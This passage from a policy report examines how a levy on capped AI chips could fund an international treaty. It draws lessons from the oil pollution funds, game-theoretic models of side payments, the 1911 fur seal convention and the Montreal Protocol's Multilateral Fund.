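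A chip treaty could copy this design by giving an international fund some of the quotas to sell. In the invented market, a fund given 2% of the quotas would sell 100,000 of them at $30,000 each, raising $3 billion a year. If weaker demand cut the rent to $10,000 a chip, the same quotas would raise $1 billion. Like any seller of quotas, the fund would also need several rival bidders.

### The oil pollution funds

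In 1967 the tanker *Torrey Canyon* ran aground off Cornwall and spilled more than 100,000 tonnes of crude oil. Governments responded with two treaties. One made shipowners liable for spills up to a limit, and the other created a fund to pay for damage above it. The system, now called the International Oil Pollution Compensation Funds, has dealt with about 150 spills. The main fund has more than 120 member states and covers up to roughly $280 million per spill, including the shipowner's share. A supplementary fund raises the total to about $1 billion for the smaller group of states that have joined it.

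Any company that receives more than 150,000 tonnes of crude or heavy fuel oil by sea in a member state in a year has to contribute to the fund. Its government reports the tonnage, and the fund bills the company. The government owes the money only if it has volunteered to. If a company refuses to pay, the fund can sue it in that country's courts, though it rarely has to.

The oil funds first work out how much they need, then set the rate. If the main fund needed £15 million and companies had received 1.5 billion tonnes of oil, each would owe a penny a tonne. The rate rises after a large spill, and in a year without one companies may owe very little. The Adaptation Fund instead spent whatever a fixed percentage raised. A chip fund could use the oil funds' method for costs it had to meet every year, such as inspections, and pay out the rest of the rent as it came in.

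The system's main weakness is that it depends on governments to report how much oil each company receives, and some report late or not at all. Governments adopted a similar scheme for chemicals and other hazardous cargoes in 1996, but it had not taken effect by 2025, partly because the many substances and importers were hard to track. Chips would be easier to track because inspectors would have to count them anyway to enforce the cap.

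The oil levy is a less encouraging precedent on size, because no international body has ever collected a charge as heavy as the proposed chip levy. The oil levy is a penny on a tonne of crude that sells for several hundred pounds. In the middle estimate, the chip levy would be about $3,900 on each H100-equivalent selling for $18,000, or 22% of the price.

### Who holds the money

France kept the tax but stopped reserving the revenue for its original purpose. Once the revenue was in the treasury, a change in budget law and a shortage of money were enough to redirect it. The oil funds and the Adaptation Fund avoided this because their money or credits never belonged to a national government.

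A chip levy collected by Washington or Taipei would face the same risk as the French tax, and governments would be far more tempted to keep the money. In the middle case, they would have to give up $68 billion a year that their own voters could see being collected. Most politicians could ignore the Unitaid ticket levy because it was small, at least until France tried to raise a large sum from it.

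Paying the levy directly to an international fund would be safer but harder to start. The American campaign against the shipping charge emphasized that a UN body would receive the money. Congress would also have to let American companies pay the fund for as long as the treaty lasted, and give up deciding each year where the money went. As a compromise, states could keep most of the levy and assign a small, fixed share of the quotas to the fund. No finance minister could then redirect the fund's income, though a government could still withdraw from the treaty.

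### What the payers get

Oil companies got shared insurance for their money. Without the fund, a large spill might have led each coastal state to pass its own, harsher law. The industry had already seen the advantage of shared insurance and set up a voluntary compensation scheme in 1971. Developers of carbon projects got an even better deal, because they gave up only 2% of credits that would have had no value without the treaty.

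Chip quotas resemble carbon credits because their value would come from the cap. With competing sellers, a company that paid a $20,000 levy on each chip would still make $10,000 more per chip than it did before the cap. But a dominant firm might lose from the cap even before any levy, and under the low revenue estimate the whole industry would. Nvidia would then owe the levy while already earning less than it does now, so it would not get the kind of bargain that the oil companies got.

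It could offer the company a single charge in place of several. Shipowners have sought the same thing through the International Chamber of Shipping, which has asked for the IMO's rules to replace regional carbon prices so that ships do not pay twice for the same emissions. The Chamber was disappointed when the December talks ended without a deal. Chipmakers facing separate charges in the United States, Taiwan and South Korea might prefer one agreed rate for the same reason.

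The shipping charge had support from the shipowners who would pay it, and they could also expect to pass on much of the cost. Williams and Sutton cite a study of more than 500 voyages after the EU began charging ships for carbon, in which carriers passed on the full cost on nearly 90% of them, often with a markup. But the shipowners' support was not enough, because governments that sold oil or objected to the tax on principle opposed the charge.

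### How a large state can block a levy

The United States succeeded at the IMO by putting economic pressure on smaller countries not to vote for the framework. It had one vote and no veto, and its merchant fleet was far too small to stop the framework by objecting after adoption, which would have taken objections from a third of the parties or from states with half the world's tonnage.

The oil funds have worked without the United States, which never joined. After the *Exxon Valdez* spill in 1989, it set up its own fund with a tax on each barrel. Its absence did the international system little harm, because insurance against spills in Japanese or French waters is useful to Japan or France whatever the United States does. But a cap on AI chips would achieve little if the United States stayed out, because its companies could keep designing and buying unlimited chips.

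Washington would therefore have close to a veto over both the cap and the levy. It would have less need to threaten Taiwan or the Netherlands, since it could decline to sign. But it could also protect a levy it wanted with the same power it used against the shipping charge. A country reluctant to let an international fund bill its packaging plants would find it hard to refuse if the United States had made the levy part of the price of advanced chips.

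American support could also disappear between signing and collection. The United States had a different president when it took part in setting the IMO's climate goals in 2023. The IMO's secretary-general, Arsenio Dominguez, told reporters in December that he had not foreseen how drastically the world would change during the negotiations. The framework needed at least 16 months between adoption and entry into force, and its first payments would have come later. A chip treaty that started collecting as soon as the cap took effect would give opponents less time to organise, and governments already receiving the money would have a reason to defend the treaty.

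### New money or old aid?

Rich governments may respond to a levy for poor countries by cutting ordinary aid, so a levy that raises a billion dollars may increase total aid by less than that. Economists call the money that would not have been given without the levy "additional". It is hard to measure because nobody can observe what a government would have given otherwise. American states that reserve lottery profits for schools provide a domestic comparison. The economists William Evans and Ping Zhang found that school spending in those states rose by less than the profits set aside for it.

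France's accounts show how the substitution can happen. When the government abolished the earmark, it created a budget line of €738 million to replace it. This equalled the old fund's revenue from airline tickets (€210 million) and the tax on share trading (€528 million) (Berville 2025, *Amendement n° II-1179*). The government promised to protect the new line, and Husson and colleagues report that in 2025 it spent the full €738 million while cancelling €153 million of other aid spending during the year.

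The protection has since weakened. The government raised the tax on share trading from 0.3% to 0.4% but gave the solidarity fund none of the extra revenue. In the 2026 budget, it moved more of the foreign ministry's health and education spending into the fund without adding money, according to Focus 2030's *2026 Finance Bill*. The fund kept its full nominal budget, while overall aid fell by 18%, or €803 million, which is more than the fund was worth.

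An independent fund prevents governments from taking the levy revenue, but it cannot stop them from cutting their other aid. A chip levy could raise enough to make such cuts tempting. The middle estimate of its revenue is about a third of the official aid rich countries gave in 2024, which was a little over $210 billion. A treaty could require donors to keep their aid above the average of recent years, but the record on such promises is poor. The UN climate convention of 1992 promised developing countries "new and additional" money, and its members have never agreed on how to tell whether those countries received it.

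Substitution would matter little for payments to Taiwan, South Korea or the Netherlands, which receive no aid that donors could cut, but it would matter a great deal for payments to excluded states. Suppose the chip fund paid a poor country $1 billion a year for keeping to the treaty, and donors cut the country's ordinary aid by $800 million a year. If donors would restore that aid once the fund stopped paying, breaking the treaty would cost the country only $200 million a year.

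## When can side payments bring states into an agreement?

A side payment is money or goods that one state gives another to join an agreement or keep to it. Economists have mostly studied these payments in the context of pollution, where every country gains from restraint but would like the others to bear the cost. In the simplest models, payments between similar states achieve little, because the states meant to pay do better by leaving. Payments work better when a few states want the agreement much more than the rest do and the agreement needs every one of those few. The North Pacific Fur Seal Convention of 1911 came close to meeting these conditions and lasted almost 30 years. A cap on AI chips would resemble the convention in some ways, but a state that broke the cap might gain a lead over its rivals worth far more than any payment.

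### Ten identical states

Suppose there are ten identical states. Restraint costs a state 2.5 and gives each of the ten, including itself, a benefit of 1. A state that restrained itself alone would have a net loss of 1.5, so none does. If all ten restrained themselves, each would have a net gain of 10 − 2.5 = 7.5.

No court can force a state to keep such a promise, so economists look for self-enforcing agreements, meaning ones that no member wants to leave and no outsider wants to join.

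| States that restrain themselves | Each of them gets | Each outsider gets |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.5 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 3 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 4 |
| 10 | 7.5 | no outsiders |

Three states can form a self-enforcing agreement. Each gets a net 0.5. If one leaves, the other two stop cooperating too, because each would pay 2.5 for a benefit of 2, and the leaver would get nothing. A fourth state has no reason to join, since it gets 3 outside and would get only 1.5 inside.

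In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, Barrett (1994) concluded from two models of this kind that such agreements achieve little when many countries share a resource. The UN's food and agriculture agency, FAO, works through one of Barrett's examples, in which ten countries choose how much pollution to cut. Only three sign, and their agreement raises the world's net benefit from 38,000 to 57,200, while full cooperation would raise it to 200,000. The number of signatories varies from none to all, depending on the assumptions. But when many countries are involved, a large agreement forms only if it adds little to what they would have done anyway.

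### Payers who might leave

The three members in the first example could offer a fourth state the 1.5 it would lose by joining. If they split this payment equally, each would pay 0.5 and end up with 1, twice what it had before. The newcomer would get 3, the same as it got outside the agreement.

However, each of the three payers could now do better by leaving. The other two and the newcomer would still form a group of three, which is worth maintaining, so the leaver would get 3 instead of 1. The payments work only if something commits the payers to stay.

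Carraro and Siniscalco (1993), in *Strategies for the international protection of the environment*, found that members can enlarge an agreement, even to include every country, by paying newcomers out of their own gains, as long as there is some form of commitment. In the example, three committed states could pay the other seven 1.5 each, and all ten would restrain themselves. Finus (2004), in *Modesty pays*, objects that this follows almost trivially from assuming commitment, which a self-enforcing treaty by definition lacks. The objection is fair, but the result still shows that negotiators need to bind the payers as well as the states they pay.

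Parkash Chander and Henry Tulkens reached a more hopeful conclusion in 1997 by assuming that when a state or group of states leaves, the remaining states stop cooperating and each acts in its own interest. A state that left a ten-member agreement would then get nothing instead of 7.5, so it would stay. They also proposed a formula for payments when states differ, which divides the total cost of restraint in proportion to what each state gains from it. They showed that, with these payments, no group of states could do better by leaving.

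This result depends on a threat that is hard to believe, that the other nine states would give up if one left. They could still get 6.5 each by carrying on, and would get nothing by giving up. *Asymmetry, optimal transfers and international environmental agreements*, a working paper on climate agreements, also gives a numerical example in which the formula fails conditions that a well-designed sharing rule should meet.

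### Holding out for payment

When three committed states pay the other seven, each payer gets 4 and each paid state gets 9. Every state therefore has a reason to refuse to sign and wait to be paid.

Hoel and Schneider (1997), in *Incentives to participate in an international environmental agreement*, examined what this does to an agreement on emissions. They assumed that a state outside the agreement suffers in other ways, such as a worse reputation or lost trade, and suffers more as more states join. They compared a policy in which the signatories compensate outsiders for cutting emissions with one in which the signatories commit themselves never to pay. The table gives their results for a case where the best outcome for the world is to cut emissions to 40% of their unrestrained level.

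| Number of states | Signatories without payments | Signatories with payments | Emissions without payments | Emissions with payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 8 | 40% | 40% |
| 10 | 9 | 6 | 51% | 62% |
| 20 | 14 | 3 | 70% | 88% |
| 100 | 54 | 3 | 82% | 98% |

With 100 states, payments reduce the number of signatories from 54 to 3. Those three pay the other 97 to cut emissions, but they buy very small cuts because they count only the damage they suffer themselves. The world would be better off if everyone knew that non-signatories would never be paid.

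Hoel and Schneider warn against basing policy on one example, and the exact numbers depend on the penalty they assumed for staying outside the agreement. The contrast between small and large groups still matters for chips, because a chip cap would need only about six producing states, and in their example every state signs under either policy when there are eight or fewer.

If a government expected a treaty to pay for every chip factory that closed, it might build more factories before signing, which would be worse than waiting to sign.

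### When states differ

In *International Cooperation for Sale* (2001), Barrett found that side payments are far more effective when states differ greatly. To see why, suppose that in the first example three states still gain 1 from each act of restraint, but the other seven gain nothing. Each of those seven will restrain itself only if it is paid 2.5. An extra act of restraint is worth 3 to the first three states together, so they gain 0.5 from each one they buy.

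If the three payers pay all seven other states, all ten states restrain themselves. Each payer gets 10, minus 2.5 for its own restraint and 5.83 for its share of the payments, which leaves 1.67. Without payments it would get 0.5. Chander and Tulkens's formula would divide the cost in the same way. If one payer left, the other two would gain only 2 between them from each act of restraint, which costs 2.5, so they would stop paying and stop restraining themselves. The payer that left would then get nothing. These payments hold without any commitment, because the seven paid states don't care about restraint and could never take a payer's place.

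A worried state gains nothing by holding out, since no one else could afford to pay it. But this holds only while every payer is needed. If five states were worried instead of three, one could leave and the other four would carry on.

Later studies support Barrett's result. Fuentes-Albero and Rubio (2010), in *Can international environmental cooperation be bought?*, found that differences between countries have little effect on cooperation without payments, but that with payments, cooperation can grow as countries differ more in how much the pollution harms them. Finus and McGinty (2015), in *The Anti-paradox of Cooperation*, found that differences can increase cooperation when the payments are well designed.

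Some states benefit enough from restraint to act alone. According to FAO's *International environmental agreements reconsidered*, the EPA estimated in 1988 that the Montreal Protocol would cost the United States $21 billion but bring it benefits of about $1.4 trillion even if no other country complied, and $3.6 trillion under the full agreement. The United States therefore had little reason to abandon its own cuts and good reason to help pay for cuts in other countries. The Multilateral Fund later helped pay for such cuts.

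### The fur seal convention

In *Environment and Statecraft*, Barrett argues that a treaty has to change states' incentives so that cooperating is in their interest. The book's first case is the fur seal treaty.

Northern fur seals breed on a few islands in the North Pacific but spend much of their lives at sea. The largest herd breeds on the Pribilof Islands, which the United States acquired from Russia with Alaska in 1867. On land, hunters could choose which animals to kill. Bertram's *Pribilof Fur Seals* explains that one bull can serve up to a hundred cows, so hunters could kill many young males without harming the herd. Hunters at sea, many of them Canadian or Japanese, killed seals of any age and either sex. Many of the females they killed were pregnant, and many wounded animals escaped or sank. NOAA's *Fur seal harvest on St. Paul Island* estimates that the Pribilof herd, which once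 numbered several million, had fallen to 216,000 by 1912.

Earlier attempts to stop this had failed. The United States and Britain went to arbitration in 1893 after American patrols seized Canadian ships, but *The Bering Sea Fur Seal Arbitration* (2024) describes the arbitration as a failed attempt to save the seals. In 1897 the United States, Japan and Russia signed a convention that could take effect only if Britain, which acted for Canada, joined. Britain refused, according to the University of Oregon's *Convention for the preservation of the fur seal and sea otter*.

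The 1911 agreement, *International Convention—Fur Seals* (U.S. Government, 1911), offered Canada and Japan a share of the seal harvest. All four states banned their citizens from hunting seals at sea north of the 30th parallel, except for indigenous people who hunted from canoes without guns. The states that owned breeding islands could keep killing seals there but had to hand over some of the skins.

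| Owner of the islands | Skins it gave away | Skins it kept |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 15% to Canada, 15% to Japan | 70% |
| Russia | 15% to Canada, 15% to Japan | 70% |
| Japan | 10% each to the United States, Canada and Russia | 70% |

The herd needed time to recover, so at first there would be few skins to share. The United States therefore paid Britain and Japan $200,000 each when the convention took effect, and later kept skins of the same value from their shares. It also guaranteed each of them at least 1,000 skins a year. If it stopped the commercial killing altogether, it would instead pay each $10,000 a year, and could recover that money with 4% interest from later harvests. These guarantees lapsed if the herd fell below 100,000.

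The US government could make this offer easily because it controlled the seal harvest. *Management of Northern Fur Seals on the Pribilof Islands, Alaska, 1786-1981* (Roppel, 1984) describes how a private company held the sealing rights until its lease ran out in 1909. The government then took over the harvest itself, so it could hand over skins without taxing anyone. To share the rent on AI chips, it would first have to collect the money from companies like Nvidia.

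Other rules made cheating unprofitable. Any party's navy could seize a ship caught hunting at sea, though only the ship's own country could try the crew. All four states closed their ports to sealing ships and banned imports of North Pacific sealskins without an official mark and certificate. Barrett's slides, *International Environmental Cooperation in the 21st Century*, summarize the treaty in five steps: it banned hunting at sea, redistributed the catch, enforced participation, enforced compliance and deterred newcomers.

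The seals recovered quickly, roughly doubling in number by 1916, according to Herrington's *U.S. participation in conservation of international fishery resources*. When Bertram visited in 1949, the Pribilof herd was more than ten times its 1911 size and yielded about 70,000 skins a year, which sold for around $70 each once finished. A 15% share of that harvest was 10,500 skins. Because the payment was a share rather than a fixed sum, Canada and Japan gained from every increase in the catch.

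### Why Japan left

The convention ran for a fixed 15 years, after which any party could end it for everyone with 12 months' notice. Bertram writes that Japan was already restless in 1926, when the fixed term expired. Japan gave notice in October 1940, and the convention ended a year later.

Japan argued that the seals had recovered and were increasingly damaging its fisheries. It proposed a new agreement that would permit hunting at sea, set the number of seals in the North Pacific at 850,000 and stop the sharing of skins, in a note that the American ambassador translated for Washington (Grew (1940), in *The Ambassador in Japan (Grew) to the Secretary of State*). In a dispatch the following June, Grew suggested that Japan might be retaliating because the United States had ended a trade treaty, or hoping for large profits from sealing. But Japan had made the same argument about seals and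 fisheries for years. Grew also doubted that the profits would be large, since American import rules would probably keep the skins out of the United States.

As the herd grew, Japan received more skins, but the herd also ate more fish, and Japan's percentage of the skins never changed. The convention allowed any party to call a conference to revise it, but it had no rule for adjusting the shares as costs changed.

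The threat that one state's exit would end the treaty for all turned out to be weak. The United States and Canada soon agreed to keep protecting the Pribilof herd, with 20% of the skins going to Canada, and the Soviet Union protected its own seals. The first example predicts this, because the remaining states continue if they still benefit. Japan attacked Pearl Harbor less than seven weeks after the convention ended, so war soon cut short any test of whether the seals could survive without Japan's cooperation. In 1957 the four countries signed a new convention, which again gave Canada and Japan 15% shares and lasted until 1984.

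### States that can block a chip cap

The best reason to think payments could help a chip cap is that few states produce the chips. Some proposals would also deny advanced chips to states that stay out, a penalty much like the one Hoel and Schneider assumed.

But a small group also gives each member more power. In the pollution models, one country's refusal makes only a modest difference. A chip cap would achieve little without the United States, and China could undermine it as its own chip industry grew. A state with that much influence can demand more than it would lose by joining. Suppose a cap is worth 100 to the states that want it, and five reluctant states would lose 10 each. Covering their losses would cost 50 and leave a gain of 50. If each held out for 25, they would demand 125 in total and there would be no cap, even though every state could have gained from one. Britain's refusal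 in 1897 delayed protection for the seals by 14 years.

American pressure would probably keep Taiwan and South Korea from holding out for long, so the hardest bargaining would be between the United States and China.

### A disputed benefit

In 1911 the seal herd was visibly shrinking, and afterwards officials counted or estimated the seals every year. By contrast, governments disagree about whether a growing supply of AI chips is dangerous, and a successful cap would produce no comparable evidence. In the first example's terms, some governments might value an act of restraint at 1, others at zero, and others at a negative amount because they expect AI to make them richer.

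Barrett's result suggests that the worried states should pay those that are not worried. That could work if the United States were among the worried states, because it has the most money and the most influence over the supply chain. If it were not, the worried states would have to pay the United States, which has the most to lose. Even the middle estimate of levy revenue, $68 billion a year, is well below the $115.8 billion that Nvidia took in during its latest quarter, and most of the levy would come from American companies.

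Paying states out of the scarcity rent would still reduce one weakness of the models. A government that paid from its own budget could save money by leaving, as the payers in the first example could, but it would be less tempted to leave if a levy supplied the money. Suppose a levy gave each of the ten identical states 1.5 and stopped paying any that left. A member would get 9 whether it stayed or left, so slightly more than 1.5 would keep all ten in without any commitment. The threat to stop payments would have to be credible, and the levy would have to keep raising money after a state left.

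A large producer that left the agreement could damage the levy and profit by selling chips at the high price the cap had created, whereas a polluter that quits a treaty saves only the cost of restraint. In the invented market with competing sellers, a state that made an extra 500,000 chips would lower the price from $40,000 to $38,000. If each chip cost $10,000 to make, its makers would earn $14 billion a year above cost. Members could refuse to import the chips, as the seal convention's parties refused uncertified skins. Since most AI chips go to the United States, an American import ban alone would close much of the market, but the state could still use the chips itself.

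### A lead that money cannot match

Seal hunters who broke the ban could gain only skins, but a government that secretly built a large stock of chips might hope for a lasting military or economic lead. To use invented figures, if a treaty paid that government $15 billion a year, and it believed that cheating had a 5% chance of winning a lead worth $1 trillion, cheating would have an expected value of $50 billion, more than three years of payments. If inspections cut the chance of success to 1%, that value would fall to $10 billion, and the payment might be enough to deter cheating. This suggests that spending on inspections could reduce how much states need to be paid.

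Fear of a rival's lead would also make one departure more dangerous than it was in the seal agreement. If either China or the United States left the cap, the other would be unlikely to keep limiting its own supply of chips while its rival expanded. Chander and Tulkens's assumption that everyone stops cooperating after one departure is therefore more plausible here than it is for pollution. The risk of collapse gives both countries a strong reason to stay if they value the cap, but a false alarm about cheating could also end it.

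How much a government values a lead in AI depends on where it stands in the same dispute about danger. A government that expects powerful AI to escape its makers' control would see little advantage in building it first, and might accept a cap for a modest payment. One that expects to stay in control of the AI might refuse even the entire scarcity rent.

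## What did the Montreal Protocol's Multilateral Fund buy?

The Montreal Protocol's Multilateral Fund is the best-known case of rich countries paying poorer ones to join a treaty that limits production. Since 1991 it has approved about $4.5 billion in grants to 144 developing countries, which have almost stopped making and using the chemicals the treaty first targeted. China and India probably would not have joined without the money. But this modest sum was enough only because cheap substitutes existed and the treaty banned trade with countries that stayed outside. A cap on AI chips could include a similar trade ban, but there is no harmless substitute for computing power on the market.

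### Why China and India stayed out

The 1987 Protocol let a developing country that used less than 0.3 kilograms of ozone-depleting chemicals per person each year wait ten years longer than rich countries before making cuts. It encouraged rich countries to provide aid and credit, but it created no fund and set no amounts. China and India refused to sign. Most of their citizens did not yet own a refrigerator, and a handful of Western companies held the patents on likely substitutes. The two countries led the developing world in demanding that industrialised countries pay the whole extra cost of giving up the chemicals, according to *The Multilateral Fund for the Implementation of the Montreal Protocol* (Kelly 2004), an evaluation for the World Bank.

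The demand was hard to refuse because China and India had about 2 billion people between them by 1990. At 0.3 kilograms each, those people would have used 600,000 tonnes a year, almost twice what the United States produced in 1986, and the two countries faced no limit if they stayed outside the treaty.

The United States at first opposed any new money, partly because it feared setting a precedent for climate change. It dropped its opposition shortly before the parties met in London in June 1990. The London Amendment created a fund to pay the "agreed incremental costs" of developing countries, on top of existing aid, and promised them new technology on fair terms. For 1991 to 1993 the parties set a budget of $160 million, which would rise to $240 million if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

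The extra $80 million was a small part of what the two countries eventually received. By 2004 the fund had allocated more than $450 million to China alone, about 30% of all the funding it had approved.

### How the fund works

Richer countries owe the fund contributions based on the scale the United Nations uses for its own budget. No country's share may exceed 22%, according to the *Assessment of the Funding Requirement for the Replenishment of the Multilateral Fund* (2026) by the treaty's Technology and Economic Assessment Panel. Countries agreed on $360 million in new contributions for 2027 to 2029, so the largest donor would owe at most about $26 million a year.

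An Executive Committee of seven richer and seven developing countries approves the spending, and its chair alternates between the two groups each year. The committee normally decides by consensus, so neither donors nor recipients can set terms or award money alone. The World Bank and three UN agencies carry out most of the projects.

The fund pays only incremental costs, the extra costs that a country or firm bears to comply with the treaty. They include new equipment, patents, training and the early retirement of old machines. For example, a hypothetical refrigerator factory that uses 50 tonnes of CFCs a year needs $500,000 of new equipment and $100,000 of licences and training. Its new chemicals also cost $60,000 more than the old ones in the first year, which brings the total to $660,000. If a foreign company owns a fifth of the factory, the fund covers only the local share, or $528,000.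 This is $10.56 for each kilogram of yearly CFC use that the project eliminates. The committee sets a ceiling per kilogram for each industry, so a factory with unusually high costs would have to pay some of them itself. The owner would also pay for any expansion of the factory.

The formula is meant to leave a firm no better or worse off. It also limited what a reluctant country could demand. China and India had enough power over the treaty's success to ask for a share of its enormous benefits, but the formula confined the bargaining to matters like the price of foam machines. The committee also refused to pay for converting any factory built after July 1995, which removed most of the temptation to build a plant in order to be paid for closing it.

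The committee first approved grants one factory at a time, then moved to multi-year agreements, in which a government accepts a falling limit for a whole industry or country and receives the money in instalments. Kelly explains that a 2001 reform tied this funding more closely to compliance. In plans to phase out HCFCs, a group of chemicals that replaced many CFCs, the last 10% of the money for repair workshops comes in the plan's final year.

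### Paying chemical plants to close

China became the world's largest producer of CFCs after rich countries ended most of their production in 1996. In 1999 the Executive Committee agreed to pay China and India to close their CFC plants permanently. The table uses Kelly's figures for the two deals. The last row divides each grant by the yearly production it was meant to end.

| | China | India |
|---|---|---|
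| Grant | $150 million | $82 million |
| Yearly production to end | 45,000 tonnes | 22,000 tonnes |
| Grant per kilogram | $3.33 | $3.73 |

China was to receive its money over 11 years, an average of less than $14 million a year. Production had to fall in annual steps, and outside inspectors checked the plants. The Chinese government also used its own regulations, pricing policies and penalties. China stopped making CFCs for general use in 2007 and India in 2008, both ahead of the 2010 deadline.

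The Fund made a single payment to China of only $3.33 for each kilogram of annual CFC production it permanently gave up. By comparison, a kilogram of the most common CFCs sold wholesale in the United States for about $20 in 1994, because a cap had made them scarce there. China's price was low partly because the treaty would have ended this production by 2010 anyway, so the grants bought out plants with only about a decade left to run. Developing countries had also faced no cap until 1999, so their producers had never earned the American scarcity rent. A chip factory that closed under a permanent global cap would give up many years of sales at prices raised by the cap, so its owners would expect much more compensation.

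The closures did not quite last. After 2012, scientists noticed that emissions of CFC-11, one of the main CFCs, were rising, and later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Foam makers there were using it illegally because it cost less than the legal alternatives. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group that exposed the trade, says in *An urgent need to reduce emissions* (2025) that the episode revealed major gaps in the treaty's monitoring. Emissions fell again after the Chinese authorities cracked down. The fund had paid to close known plants but could not stop anyone from building small new ones.

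### What the grants achieved

The Multilateral Fund's *Pioneering environmental change* reports that by June 2026 the fund had approved 10,584 projects and completed 86% of them. It also reports that 510,094 tonnes of production and consumption of ozone-depleting chemicals had ended since 1991, with each chemical weighted by the damage it does to the ozone layer.

Dividing the grants by the tonnes gives a rough figure of about $9 a kilogram. The same kilogram can be counted twice, once at the plant that made it and once at the factory that used it, which makes the figure too low. Some of the money has also gone towards reducing hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which replaced the older chemicals in many uses. HFCs are powerful greenhouse gases but do not harm the ozone layer, so cutting them raises the grant total without adding to the tonnes.

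Worldwide, countries have phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that serves the treaty. That figure includes the cuts in rich countries, which paid for their own.

About nine-tenths of the grants that the fund classifies by a country's level of use went to countries that used large amounts of ozone-depleting chemicals. Countries that used little received $350 million over 35 years. Because the fund was paying for compliance, it focused its spending on the countries that could do the most damage to the ozone layer, and these were seldom the places where people were poorest.

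The fund also started with the easiest targets. According to Kelly, it spent its first decade on large factories that officials could easily identify, after which countless small workshops remained. She concludes that phasing out the chemicals was efficient where there were few producers and governments enforced the rules. Advanced chips are made in only a few plants, so this approach would suit them well.

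### How much the money explains

People involved in the fund told Kelly that the treaty would have fallen behind its targets without the World Bank's help carrying out projects. They had a stake in that answer, and a count of the tonnes of ozone-depleting chemicals removed does not show how many factories would have switched anyway. At least three other things also pushed countries to phase out these chemicals.

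The first was the trade ban. From 1990, members could not import the chemicals from countries outside the treaty, and from 1993 they could not export to those countries. They also had to stop importing refrigerators, air conditioners and other products containing CFCs from those countries. A country outside the treaty could avoid the ban by showing that it kept to the treaty's limits. Kelly notes that without such a ban, outsiders could have expanded production and undercut the members' industries. The ban also hurt outsiders more as each new country joined, because the market outside the treaty shrank.

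South Korea and Taiwan gave up CFCs without any money from the fund. South Korea had been expanding its CFC production, but it also exported cars, refrigerators and electronics to countries inside the treaty, and joined in 1992. Taiwan could not join, but it followed the rich countries' schedule anyway, largely because its exporters feared the treaty's trade ban. Both would be producing states under a chip cap, and still depend heavily on exports.

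China and India had less to fear from the ban because of their huge home markets, though both also exported the chemicals. India exported about 60% of its output in 1998 and would have lost many of those customers by staying outside the treaty. But the ban had been part of the treaty since 1987, and neither country joined in the next three years. They joined only after they were offered money and technology at the London meeting, which is the best evidence that the fund mattered. Many smaller countries needed no such offer. Mexico was the first country to ratify the treaty, in March 1988, before the fund existed.

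Substitutes also made the chemicals easy to give up. Kelly cites the World Bank's 1993 *World Development Report*, which pointed out that the chemicals were not central to any economy and that many had less harmful replacements at modest cost. Without those replacements, a share of $240 million would not have persuaded any government to give up refrigeration.

The chemical companies had commercial reasons to support a worldwide phase-out of CFCs. Du Pont and its rivals were developing substitutes, and every country that gave up CFCs became a potential customer. Some of the fund's grants paid for licences and new chemicals that such companies sold. Chipmakers under a cap would have no comparable substitute to sell, though the cap could raise the price of the chips they still made.

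Statistical studies support parts of this account. The economists James Murdoch and Todd Sandler found that many countries were cutting CFC emissions in the late 1980s, before the treaty's limits took effect, and the pattern of cuts suggested that each was following its own interest. This fits the rich countries, which had the most to gain from early cuts, but it is weak evidence about the poorer countries that the fund later paid. The economist Ulrich Wagner studied when 140 countries ratified the treaty and found that each ratification encouraged others. A trade ban would produce that pattern, although governments may also have copied their neighbours for other reasons.

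The Kigali Amendment of 2016, which limits HFCs, is a partial test of whether funding works without a trade ban, because its ban on trade with outsiders starts only in 2033. allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026) reports that 176 of the treaty's 198 parties had ratified it by mid-November 2026. By then the fund had approved plans in 91 developing countries for a total of $174.5 million, about $1.9 million each, and almost all parties had met their first targets, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026). The high ratification rate suggests that money and the distant threat of a ban, which probably influenced some governments, can persuade most countries to join when the first targets are as mild as these were.

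The fund's money was probably necessary for China and India, and it helped thousands of factories switch sooner than they could have afforded to. It would have bought far less without the trade ban and the substitutes. If a chip fund had neither, the sums in the ozone treaty would be a poor guide to how much it would need.

### Why donors paid less in 2026

Every three years the parties negotiate how much to put into the fund. On 7 November 2026, at a meeting in Kigali, they agreed on $695 million for 2027 to 2029. Only $360 million of it is new money, and the rest is carried over from earlier rounds. The table compares this with some earlier rounds, in millions of dollars. The money carried over includes interest.

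| Period | New contributions | Carried over | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1994–1996 | 455 | 55 | 510 |
| 2003–2005 | 474 | 99 | 573 |
| 2012–2014 | 400 | 50 | 450 |
| 2021–2023 | 475 | 65 | 540 |
| 2024–2026 | 526 | 439 | 965 |
| 2027–2029 | 360 | 335 | 695 |

New contributions fell by 32% from the previous round, to the lowest level since the fund's first three years, even before adjusting for inflation. The total fell by 28% and is far below what the treaty's expert panel said developing countries would need. In May the panel estimated that need at $1.28 billion to $1.76 billion. Its latest estimate, which allAfrica reported during the Kigali meeting, was $1.23 billion to $1.69 billion. The agreed sum covers 57% of the low end of that range and 41% of the high end.

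Donors had been making the case for a smaller sum for at least a year. According to EIA, the United States repeatedly argued in November 2025 that the previous round had been too large and that the Executive Committee was unlikely to approve much more than half of it. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026) records that Australia joined the United States in saying the last round had far exceeded developing countries' needs, and that New Zealand complained that overestimates had left a large surplus. The panel had started from the amounts of HFCs that the treaty allowed, but donors wanted it to start from the lower amounts that countries actually used.

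The donors had a point. A surplus of $335 million is more than a third of the previous budget. The panel itself found that China and India, the two developing countries whose HFC production it considered, were already producing well below the limits that would apply by 2029. The panel also assumed in its estimate that every remaining developing country would ratify the Kigali Amendment by 2029, which it admitted was optimistic.

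But the surplus cannot explain the whole cut. If donors had only wanted to avoid paying twice, they could have added $630 million to the $335 million and kept the total at $965 million. Instead they cut both their own contributions and the total. Tight budgets were probably part of the reason, since the Earth Negotiations Bulletin reported that delegations were acutely aware of them in July. Developing countries had asked for a sum matching the panel's estimate, and many delegates in Kigali said the agreed figure fell short of real needs, according to EcoPortal's *Las Partes aprobaron una reposición de 695 millones de dólares* (2026).

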